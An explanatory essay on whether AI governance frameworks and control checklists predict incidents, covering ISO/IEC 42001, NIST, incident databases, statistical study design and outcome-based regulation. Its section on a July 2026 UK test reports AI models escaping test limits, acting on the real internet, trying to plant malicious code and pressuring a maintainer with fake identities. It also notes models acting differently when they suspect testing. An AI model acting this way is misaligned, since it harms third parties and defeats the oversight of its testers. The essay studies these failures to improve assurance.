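In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared individual security controls by matching customers' answers to a questionnaire with their claims. Customers who said they had hardened their systems, by removing unneeded features and tightening settings, were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident as those who had not. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, made much less difference.

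That ranking should be interpreted cautiously, because customers reported their own controls when applying for insurance, and Marsh McLennan sells both insurance and security advice. Insurers had also begun to require multi-factor authentication. If nearly every customer has a control, as nearly every public company has an audit committee, its presence cannot distinguish safer customers from riskier ones, even if it stops many attacks.

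### Lists for doing and lists for assessing

The surgical and intensive care lists are action checklists, which people use while they do the work. A control framework gives an assessor a list to use afterwards. The two can concern the same hazard and still work very differently:

| | Action checklist | Assessor's control list |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | The operating team | An outside assessor |
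| When | Just before the first cut | Perhaps once a year |
| Typical question | Has this patient had the antibiotics? | Does the hospital have a procedure for giving antibiotics? |
| If the answer is no | The team gives them | The assessor reports a weakness |

An action checklist can prevent a failure within seconds, while an assessor's checklist can prevent one only if expecting the assessment or learning its result changes what people do later. The surgical trials tested action checklists, so they are poor evidence for AI control frameworks. The California inspections are a better comparison, but those inspectors examined actual hazards and could make employers remove them.

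The more successful lists were short, with five practices in Michigan and 19 items in the WHO's list. When Harvard School of Public Health announced the 2009 results, it said that such lists must be short, extremely simple and carefully tested in real use. Most items dealt with a known cause of harm, such as bacteria on the skin or a sponge left inside a patient. Staff went through the lists while they could still correct any problems. Hospitals measured infections or complications as well as whether staff had filled in the form.

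No trial has varied these features one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. Ontario's hospitals used similar lists at the same points but saw little change. The province published each hospital's completion rate, which in effect turned an action checklist into an assessor's measure and gave staff a reason to tick every box whether or not they had done the check.

An AI developer could write an action checklist for the engineer about to release a model. The engineer would confirm that this is exactly the version the evaluators tested, that somebody competent has approved the results, that monitoring is switched on, and that the team has practised withdrawing the model. If any check failed, the engineer could stop the release. An assessor could then watch some releases, as the Danish researchers watched operations, instead of counting completed forms. For the rarest and worst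 harms, though, the developer would have no measure like a monthly infection rate to show whether the checklist was working.

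## AI control frameworks set against records of AI incidents

Public records of AI incidents are too patchy to show whether organisations that meet a control framework have fewer failures. Most come from news reports, which rarely include how many people use a system or what controls its operator had. Compliance is also hard to score, because the frameworks mainly call for documented processes and let organisations choose which ones to apply. In July 2026, AI models that a British government institute was testing acted against real people and a real software project. Several framework objectives covered that test, but an assessor would probably have marked most of them as met. A study would need about a thousand AI systems or more in each group to answer the question, far more than the few companies that build the most advanced models could provide.

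### What the frameworks ask for

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, whether it builds AI systems or only uses them. Its main clauses require an AI policy, regular risk assessments, internal audits and a procedure for correcting problems. An annex lists controls, grouped by objective. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), an identical edition of the standard, gives this objective for the use of AI: "To ensure that the organization uses AI systems responsibly and per organizational policies." To meet it, the organisation documents its processes and goals for responsible use and ensures that people use each system as intended.

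An accountant would find that objective vague. An auditor can check payments against delivery notes, but no comparable document shows whether somebody used an AI system "responsibly", so an assessor has to rely on the organisation's own policies.

Of the annex's 38 controls, 25 require the organisation to document something, such as its data sources, its tests or its plan for telling users about incidents. Only a few directly require a result, for example that the data meet the organisation's quality requirements. The main clauses partly make up for this by requiring the organisation to monitor whether its controls work. But organisations don't have to use every control in the annex and may design their own, so two organisations with the same certificate can have quite different safeguards.

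The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map (work out what the system is for and what could go wrong), measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which the institute is now revising, says the recommended actions "do not constitute a checklist" and lets users pick the parts that suit them.

Some of NIST's outcomes are more demanding than the ISO controls. One is that an organisation shows, before deploying a system, that the system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Another is that the organisation measures performance in conditions similar to actual use. But each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, so a reckless company can meet the safety outcome more easily than a cautious one.

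The AI Controls Matrix is closer to a conventional checklist. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) describes version 1.1, which has 247 objectives, four more than the 2025 version. An organisation decides which of its AI systems to cover, selects the objectives that apply to its role, puts controls in place and checks them with a 320-question questionnaire. The roles include building a model, hosting it, making an application with it and buying that application. Selecting objectives by role is useful because a hospital that buys a chatbot can't protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and the company that built the model can't see how nurses use it.

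The Cloud Security Alliance is also writing an annex on catastrophic risks. According to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026), the alliance planned to turn risk scenarios into auditable controls between June and September 2026, try them out in the first half of 2027, and publish results for named organisations later that year.

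Companies that build the most advanced models also publish safety frameworks of their own. These typically name the dangerous abilities that the company will test for and the safeguards that a model with those abilities needs. Some company rules are very specific. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a list for outside organisations that test its models with the usual protections against hacking reduced. The tester should:

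- keep the model in a closed environment, with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation
- confirm that the model can solve the task by legitimate means
- tell the model what it may and may not do
- monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

An assessor could check every item on this list. But Anthropic published it in August 2026, after models had caused incidents in outside tests, so the list partly records what had just gone wrong.

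### Who decides whether an organisation conforms

The frameworks differ as much in who does the judging as in what they require:

| Framework | Who judges conformity |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An outside certification body |
| NIST framework | The organisation itself |
| AI Controls Matrix, Level 1 | The organisation, using the questionnaire |
| AI Controls Matrix, Level 2 | An ISO/IEC 42001 certification body, plus automated scoring |
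| Companies' own frameworks | Mainly the company, sometimes with outside testers |

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is a separate standard for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, and is meant to make those bodies competent, consistent and reliable. This addresses a real problem, since auditors missed weak accounting controls partly because they lacked expertise. But as with a clean control report, outsiders can't tell from a certificate alone whether an organisation barely passed or passed easily.

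Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) describes the two levels of the AI Controls Matrix. Level 2 relies on an ISO certificate, so a customer who sees both Level 2 and the certificate does not have two independent opinions.

Some frameworks are presented as validated, but the validation may not show that they make AI safer. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes a scheme that links laws, standards, assessment procedures, measuring tools and certification. The paper validates the scheme with case studies of AI fairness and incident reporting, in which it helps to identify missing standards and procedures. This is evidence that the scheme is thorough, but testing whether it makes AI safer would require comparing organisations that follow it with others that don't.

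### What the incident databases record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how two of the best-known public records of AI incidents acquire their entries. One, the AI Incident Database, relies on people to send in reports, mostly news articles, which human editors sort into incidents. By the time of the study, it had received 5,866 submissions and held 1,460 incidents. Because 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions, the record depends heavily on what a small group of people happen to read.

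The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles from a commercial service. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident. The larger total doesn't mean the monitor covers six times as many real events, because its software groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit reported months after an accident may become a second incident. The monitor also picks up general articles about trends, which describe no particular event.

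Both databases miss most AI harms, and some kinds far more than others. For an incident to be included, somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues treat these steps as six filters. Suppose each filter removes half of the remaining incidents of one kind. Only 1.6% (0.5⁶) will reach the database. If each filter removes only 20% of the remaining incidents of another kind, 26% (0.8⁶) will reach it, and the second kind will look 17 times as common even if both happen equally often.

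A shocking answer from an American chatbot passes these filters easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes probably won't, especially in a country where few people speak English. Each borrower may be unaware that others had the same experience, and the lender may replace the model before anyone spots the pattern.

Incidents can also be hard to count and to assign to an organization. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers the British test of July 2026, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions. A researcher linking incidents to control scores could count this as one incident or 19, and could assign it to either developer, to the institute that ran the test, or to all three.

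### Reporting, exposure and harm

A count of recorded incidents combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms recorded.

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as the number of conversations with a chatbot. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure. If the number of recorded incidents doubles, the system may have become more dangerous, but twice as many people may be using it, or journalists may be reporting more of the incidents that occur.

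Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these quantities for conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They wanted to know how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using a language model, the researchers estimated that these entries represented 2 harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two general reports, one of them a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

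For a better estimate, the researchers combined user numbers with OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and how often different models responded badly in its tests. The results were:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
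| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful responses rose by two-thirds while the rate per conversation fell by almost half. Chatbots had probably become safer for each user, but a regulator who saw only the first figure would think they were becoming more dangerous.

The absolute figures are probably too high. OpenAI tested its models on conversations chosen because they were challenging, and the researchers applied those results to every conversation of this kind, including those with other companies' chatbots. The fall is more believable because OpenAI replaced its default model during 2025, and by its own measurements the new one responded much better. Even so, allowing for rough margins of error, the researchers put the probability that use had risen while harm per conversation fell at only 59%.

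This is some evidence that changing a model can reduce harm. The researchers did not examine whether OpenAI met a control framework, so the result isn't evidence that meeting one reduces harm.

The method also works best for comparing one year with another. If a database records 5% of harms in both years, the missing 95% don't affect the trend. But a study of control frameworks has to compare organisations, which may differ in how many of their harms become public. An organisation with good monitoring will discover more of its own incidents and may be more willing to publish them. Suppose incidents occur each year at 4% of systems with weak controls and 2% of systems with strong controls. If the organisations with weak controls notice only half of their incidents and the others notice all of them, both groups will record a rate of 2%, and the framework will appear useless.

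Deliberate misuse is even harder to measure, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attacks usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### What followed 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) looked for signs of controls in reports of 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database. It excluded scams, misinformation and other deliberate misuse. Software searched the reports for keywords suggesting that the organisation had met particular requirements of the EU AI Act, the NIST framework or European data-protection law.

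Reports on 57.5% of the incidents mentioned that the system was recalled, suspended or withdrawn, usually after harm had occurred and outsiders had complained. Evidence of earlier precautions was much rarer, with continuous monitoring in only 9.4% of the incidents and a data-protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to people's personal data, in 0.4%. Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the rest.

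The withdrawals are the more reliable finding, because newspapers usually mention that a company has taken its product offline but have much less reason to describe its monitoring system or an unpublished risk assessment. Many of the organisations may have had these controls without anyone writing about them. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing evidence may reflect a gap in reporting, but still call several of these controls "absent".

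In their most striking result, they counted 87.5% of internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the EU requirement to monitor systems in use, compared with 5.3% of the others. They suggest that monitoring may directly improve compliance. But their evidence of monitoring included how an incident was detected, so an incident detected by a company's own monitoring was almost certain to count as compliant. In addition, the EU adopted the AI Act only in June 2024, more than four years after the sample begins.

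A larger sample or better coding would not turn this into evidence that controls predict incidents, because every system in the sample had one. The study found no sign of the required monitoring in 77.1% of cases. Whether that matters depends on how common monitoring is among systems that had no incident, which nobody measured:

| Incident-free systems with no sign of monitoring | Odds of an incident without monitoring, compared with the odds with it |
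|---|---|
| 50% | 3.4 times as high |
| 77% | The same |
| 90% | 0.4 times as high |

The 77.1% could therefore mean that monitoring protects people, makes no difference, or is associated with more recorded incidents. To tell which, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of similar systems without incidents, like the one in Beasley and colleagues' study of fraud companies.

Another difficulty is hindsight, because an analyst who already knows what went wrong can nearly always find an objective that fits in a list of 247. An assessor working beforehand has to decide which of those objectives deserve attention.

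### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In late July 2026, it gave seven models a computer security challenge on a simulated network and ran the challenge 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that in 10 of those runs, models went beyond the exercise and acted on the real internet. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

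To measure what the models could do, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was then standard in AISI's tests of this kind but no longer is.

This case is unusual because the exposure, meaning the number of runs, is known. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs combined. If the runs were independent, the true rate for Mythos 5 in this test could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. But the uncertainty is greater than that because the runs were not fully independent: one model left material online that models in later runs found and used. The figures apply only to this test, which was run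 without the models' filters and with internet access.

Several objectives in the general frameworks bear on what went wrong. What an assessor would have concluded in June is necessarily a guess:

| What went wrong | Relevant objective or control | Likely verdict beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Models could reach the real internet with filters off | Use each system as intended (ISO) | Met, because AISI had chosen these settings for a reason |
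| General security monitoring caught the activity only afterwards | Monitor the system in operation (ISO, NIST) | Met on paper; a live trial might have exposed the gap |
| AISI had not reconsidered an old judgement about the risk | Reassess risks after significant changes (ISO) | Possibly a weakness, if the assessor compared dates |
| Some tasks wrongly implied that no legitimate solution existed | Define measures for checking the system (ISO) | Met, unless the assessor attempted the tasks |

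AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An assessor could have noticed that the risk assessment was older than the models under test, which was probably the best chance of a warning. But other organisations commonly tested models with the same settings, so an assessor who objected to them would have flagged many of those organisations too. If few of those organisations had a serious incident, the warning would have been a poor predictor of one.

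Asking the model would not have helped much either, because a good answer was weak evidence of what would happen in practice, as with the manager who can explain the payment check perfectly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, reran the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less markedly.

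AISI (2026) concludes in a later article that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. None of the broad objectives in the table explicitly requires this. Anthropic's list of August 2026 comes much closer. An assessor who had used it in June would have found at least two clear failures: the monitoring could not stop a run in progress, and nobody had told the models to stay off the wider internet or leave real people alone.

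An assessment of Anthropic might also have missed the danger. In the spring of 2026, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. An assessor visiting in June would have seen controls improving rapidly. On July 30, Anthropic reported three more incidents in which its models got into real computer systems, after a third party's test environment had mistakenly left internet access open. It later admitted that the spring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations.

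Ordinary controls limited the damage. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and shut down the tests within about an hour. The reviewer who rejected the malicious code worked on the software project the model was targeting, so an assessment of AISI or Anthropic would not have included that control.

One case can't show whether frameworks predict incidents in general, but it suggests that the wording of an objective matters, since a specific list would probably have exposed problems that a broad one would not.

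### The study that would answer the question

Neither Mengesha and colleagues nor Mumtaz and colleagues compared organisations' control scores with their later incidents. A researcher could do so by copying the better accounting studies. Assessors would score the controls on a large number of AI systems at one date, without knowing which would later fail. The researcher would then count the incidents involving each system over the next year or two, excluding any already public when the assessors scored it.

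The researcher would have to count incidents per unit of exposure, which might be a thousand conversations for a customer-service chatbot or a thousand applications for a hiring tool. The researcher would also have to compare systems of similar size and purpose, because a bank's loan model can do more harm than the software that sorts its post, and will probably also have better controls.

How many systems the study needs depends on how common incidents are. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the yearly incident rates in the two groups, the number of systems needed in each is approximately

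*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance. The table applies the formula to several pairs of rates:

| Incident rate with strong controls | With weak controls | Systems needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 2% | 4% | About 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | About 3,820 |
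| 0.2% | 0.4% | About 11,700 |

With rates of 2% and 4%, the researcher would expect about 23 incidents in one group and 46 in the other. Businesses and public bodies use enough AI systems for a study of this size. An insurer could run one by asking customers about their controls before selling them a policy. The Cloud Security Alliance could also run one, using the assessments it collects.

The public databases would record too few incidents for this study. If they recorded 5% of incidents, the recorded rates would be 0.1% and 0.2%, and the study would need about 23,500 systems in each group. The researcher would have to collect incidents directly, preferably by checking a random sample of each system's logs in the same way for both groups. Otherwise, organisations with better monitoring would again appear to have more incidents because they detect more of them.

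Many AI systems also run on the same few models, so one faulty update could cause incidents in hundreds of them at once. This reduces the information that each system adds. If the systems come in clusters of 20 that share a model and a supplier, and incidents within a cluster have a correlation of 0.05, the required number of systems rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, to about 2,200 in each group.

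Even a study that did all this would show only whether control scores predict incidents. Testing whether the framework prevents incidents would require assigning the framework or the assessments at random, as California did with workplace inspections.

No such study is possible for the companies that build the most advanced models, because there are too few of these companies. Suppose that assessors score ten developers and split them into a stronger and a weaker half. Over the next year, three of the ten have a serious incident, and all three are in the weaker half. This would be weak evidence that controls work, because all three would fall in the same half one time in six even if controls made no difference. Researchers could get larger numbers by testing each developer's models thousands of times, but they would be measuring how the models behave under test, which depends only partly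 on how well the developer's controls work.

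## Assurance based on outcomes

Judging AI developers by results works best for harms that are common, easy to see and small enough for the developer to pay for. Researchers can already compare driverless taxis with human drivers by counting injuries per million miles. But a long record without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk of one, so assessors of the worst dangers still need evidence from tests, near misses and controls. California's reporting rule leaves out many of the near misses that would help most. Assessors could combine outcomes and controls by using incident data to decide which controls stay on a short list.

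### Six ways to judge by results

*Performance-Based Regulation* (2003), a law review article, traces the idea of assurance based on outcomes to the Code of Hammurabi, a set of Babylonian laws almost 4,000 years old. The code punished a builder with death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner, but it contained no rules for how to build the house.

A performance standard works the same way. It sets a result and leaves the organisation to choose how to achieve it. For example, a regulator might require that a hiring tool not reject qualified women more often than equally qualified men. The developer could meet this standard by changing the data or the model, or by having people review the decisions.

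AI developers' own standards usually concern test results before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and says the company will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to meet the higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. But a test of ability doesn't measure harm, since a model could reach the threshold and never hurt anyone.

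Mandatory incident reporting requires organisations to tell an authority about harm that has occurred. Near-miss reporting adds events that could have caused harm but did not. Reporting lets a regulator notice when several organisations have had the same problem, but it does not set an acceptable rate of harm.

Under liability law, a court makes an organisation pay for harm it has caused. The organisation then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the damages it expects to avoid. An insurer covers part of those damages in return for a premium. If the premium depends on losses, a safer organisation pays less.

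A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A hospital might claim that nurses make serious errors no more often when they check drug doses with a chatbot than when they use the reference book. It would break this claim into smaller ones about how often the chatbot is wrong and how often nurses notice, and give evidence for each. An assessor then looks for gaps in the argument.

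| Approach | What it judges | Outcome or proxy? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | Harm in use, or results in tests | Either, depending on the standard |
| Incident reporting | Harm that somebody noticed and reported | Outcome |
| Near-miss reporting | Events that could have caused harm | Proxy |
| Liability | Harm that a victim can prove in court | Outcome |
| Insurance | Past losses, plus answers about controls | Mixed |
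| Safety case | An argument from tests, controls and experience | Hybrid |

Some proxies are as good as measuring the outcome directly. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, point out that a regulator can calculate a company's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, without measuring them at the chimney. This works because chemistry fixes how much carbon dioxide a tonne of coal produces. Nobody knows of a similar fixed relationship between an AI model's test score and the harm the model will do.

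Insurance is less outcome-based than it looks. Under one traditional actuarial rule, an insurer needs 1,082 claims before it can set a customer's expected claim rate from that customer's record alone. If the customer has made only *n* claims, the record gets a weight of

√(*n* ÷ 1,082).

With ten claims, the customer's own record gets a weight of about 10%, and the average for similar customers gets the other 90%. The insurer decides which customers are similar by asking about their controls, with questions like those in Marsh McLennan's cyber questionnaires. For rare losses, then, the price of insurance depends largely on a control checklist.

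Safety cases can turn into paperwork too. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. They had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so its good record made the safety case worse.

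### When to regulate the process

Coglianese and Lazer divide an organisation's work into planning, acting and producing results, and regulators can intervene at any of these stages. A technology standard specifies which equipment or methods companies must use. A performance standard specifies the result they must achieve. Management-based regulation requires them to analyse their own risks, write a plan to control those risks and, in most versions, follow it.

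Which one suits a problem depends, in their theory, on two things. One is how cheaply the government can measure results. The other is whether the companies are alike and use stable technology:

| | Companies alike, technology stable | Companies differ, or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| Results cheap to measure | Technology or performance standard | Performance standard |
| Results expensive to measure | Technology standard | Management-based regulation |

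The reasoning assumes that companies usually know better than the government how to reduce the harm they cause, but lack enough motive to do it. If the government can measure the harm, it can give companies a motive and let them choose the method. If it can't measure the harm but every company runs the same process, it can study that process once and prescribe a fix. If it can do neither, it can still make companies use their own knowledge.

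Food safety is one example of this approach. US meat inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. Since the late 1990s, meat processors have had to find the points in production where they can remove a hazard, set a measurable limit at each point, monitor it, and act when production goes outside it. A plant that cooks chicken might set a minimum temperature. Companies choose the points and limits themselves, though government inspectors can examine their records and take samples.

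In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) put AI in the bottom right-hand cell of the table. They argue that AI systems differ too much, and change too quickly, for fixed technical rules. For instance, a model banned from using race as an input could still discriminate by learning to use postcodes. They also think AI's harmful outputs are often too numerous, too hard to define or too hard for an outsider to monitor. They accept performance tests for narrow uses, such as a car's AI-assisted brakes, which can be tested in the same way as any other brakes. General-purpose models are harder to test because people use them for many things.

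The variety of AI systems is a strong argument against prescribing how developers must build their models. It is a weaker argument against counting harm, because a regulator can count injuries from both a chatbot and a delivery robot, even though the two have little in common. The variety also makes it hard to foresee what will go wrong, which is a reason to collect good information about the harm that occurs.

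According to the theory, governments choose management-based rules when results are hard to measure, which is also when it is hardest to learn whether the rules work. Accounting researchers could test control audits only because serious errors sometimes come to light as restatements.

Management rules have had some success where results can be measured. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found toxic air pollution was lower in states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and that foodborne illnesses fell after food-safety planning became compulsory. The pollution law in Massachusetts did not require companies to follow their plans. Some may have cut pollution anyway because planning made them look for savings, and a company that uses fewer toxic chemicals also buys fewer. An AI developer would have less to gain from many safety measures, so planning alone might achieve less.

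### Can anyone measure the harm?

Relying on outcomes makes sense only if somebody can measure the harm, if it becomes visible soon enough to act on, and if the responsible party can pay for it. Most AI harms meet some of these conditions and fail others:

| Harm | Measurable? | Visible in time? | Can the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool rejects too many women | Yes, with data on applicants | Within months | Usually |
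| A chatbot encourages self-harm | Partly, because conversations are private | Often only after a tragedy | Usually |
| Thieves use a stolen model in later attacks | Poorly, because attacks are hard to trace | Perhaps years later | Sometimes |
| A model helps to kill thousands of people | Yes | No | No |

Driverless taxis are the best current example of measuring outcomes. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and Waymo, the largest operator, publishes the miles its cars have driven. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) found that Waymo's cars had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas. A follow-up study covering 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with a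 suspected serious injury than for human drivers.

Waymo employees wrote both studies, and the comparison depends partly on estimates of how many minor crashes human drivers fail to report. The studies are still much better evidence of safety than an inspection of Waymo's procedures would be, because they cover a known amount of driving on real journeys and measure the outcome people care about.

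It also shows that counting outcomes works less well when they are rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills people no more often than human drivers do. At the death rate they used, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 54% chance of causing no deaths in 56.7 million miles, although that distance was ample for assessing injuries.

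Counts are less reliable when a high number hurts the organisation doing the counting. Construction companies have this problem because clients and insurers often look at their injury rates. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, compared the injuries that 38 contractors had recorded for the US safety regulator with those they should have recorded. Contractors with a poor safety climate, where staff thought the company did not take safety seriously, left out 81% of the injuries, compared with 47% for those with a good climate.

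Suppose a good contractor has 100 injuries and a poor one has 200. At these rates, the good one will record 53 and the poor one 38, so a client who picks the lower number will hire the more dangerous company. The study can't show that pressure over injury rates caused the omissions, since companies that are careless about safety may also be careless about records, but the client would be misled either way.

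A death or a car crash is hard to hide, but an AI developer may be the only one who knows that its model deleted a customer's files. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A regulator that collected only the incidents that monitors detected would have missed these.

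### Can the responsible party pay?

Liability and insurance also fail when the harm is bigger than the company. Let *c* be the cost of a precaution, *d* the amount by which it reduces the yearly chance of an accident, *H* the harm and *A* everything the company owns. The precaution is worth taking for society if *c* is less than *dH*. The company, which can't lose more than it has, will save money only if

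*c* < *d* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*).

Suppose a developer with assets of $1 billion could spend $10 million a year to cut the annual chance of a $10 billion accident from 0.5% to 0.1%. The precaution prevents $40 million of expected harm a year, four times its cost. But it saves the developer only $4 million a year, because the developer can lose no more than its assets, so a developer that cared only about money would not take it.

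A government could require the developer to insure against the full $10 billion. The insurer would then bear the loss, so it would insist on the precaution. This fails if no insurer will sell such a policy, or if the insurer could not pay either. Coglianese and Lazer likewise treat liability as an incomplete solution, especially for problems such as pollution. For the largest AI risks, a government has to require precautions beforehand, because nobody will be able to pay afterwards.

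### When the outcome comes too late

When assurance against rare catastrophes relies on outcomes, a failure becomes clear only after a catastrophe happens, and a clean record until then is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 system-years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly rate is below 1 in 1,000. Ten developers with one leading system each would need 300 years to build that record, and would replace those systems hundreds of times along the way.

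An insurer can learn very little from a developer's clean record, even about a hundredfold difference in risk. Suppose the insurer thinks the developer's yearly risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. After ten years without a catastrophe, the probability that the yearly risk is 1 in 100 falls only from 50% to 47.5%.

Advocates of outcome-based assurance reply that regulators can use smaller events as a proxy for catastrophes. Suppose there are 200 near misses for every catastrophe, and one catastrophe every 1,000 system-years. In 100 system-years, regulators would probably see no catastrophe but about 20 near misses, enough to notice a large change. The human reviewer who rejected a model's malicious code in July 2026 turned a possible accident into a near miss, and investigators learned a lot from it.

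The ratio of 200 is invented, and nobody can measure the real ratio for AI until there have been catastrophes to count. The ratio can also change when safety improves, since an alarm that prevents half of all accidents at the last moment makes a system safer but produces more near misses. Near misses are therefore more useful for finding faults than for scoring companies.

Stress tests avoid the wait by creating dangerous situations on purpose. A developer can run thousands of them in a week, but a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. A third option is to track leading indicators, measurements that should worsen before harm occurs. For an AI developer, these could include how many alerts staff investigate within an hour or how many models run without monitoring.

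All of these substitutes can mislead. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The Baker Panel, which investigated safety at the company's US refineries, concluded in 2007 that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. Those injuries were mostly falls, cuts and the like, which have different causes from explosions, so the injury rate, though accurate, was the wrong measure of process safety.

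An indicator therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it. Researchers could score a group of models on a stress test, then count each model's ordinary incidents per million tasks in deployment. If the scores don't predict which models delete files without permission, there is little reason to think they predict anything worse. Accurate predictions would be useful evidence for the test, but even extensive checks against smaller incidents can't establish that it predicts catastrophes, because minor and major failures may have different causes, as Texas City illustrates.

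### What developers must report

Several governments now require reports of AI incidents, and their definitions determine what anyone can learn from them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" it recognises:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
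- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone suffers harm. The law would probably not have covered the worst event in the British tests of July 2026. The model attacked a real software project, but nobody was injured, and it tried to deceive the project's maintainer, not the model's developer. The same month, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law would probably not have covered that either, unless the models had deceived OpenAI to do it. Both companies disclosed what had happened, but other developers may not.

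New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses California's definition. An earlier version set a much higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

European rules treat the most capable general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their legal duties. The code covers serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights, even if they have not yet caused other harm.

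| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious harm | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| EU code of practice (general-purpose models) | Serious harm or a serious security breach | As above, plus 5 days for a breach |

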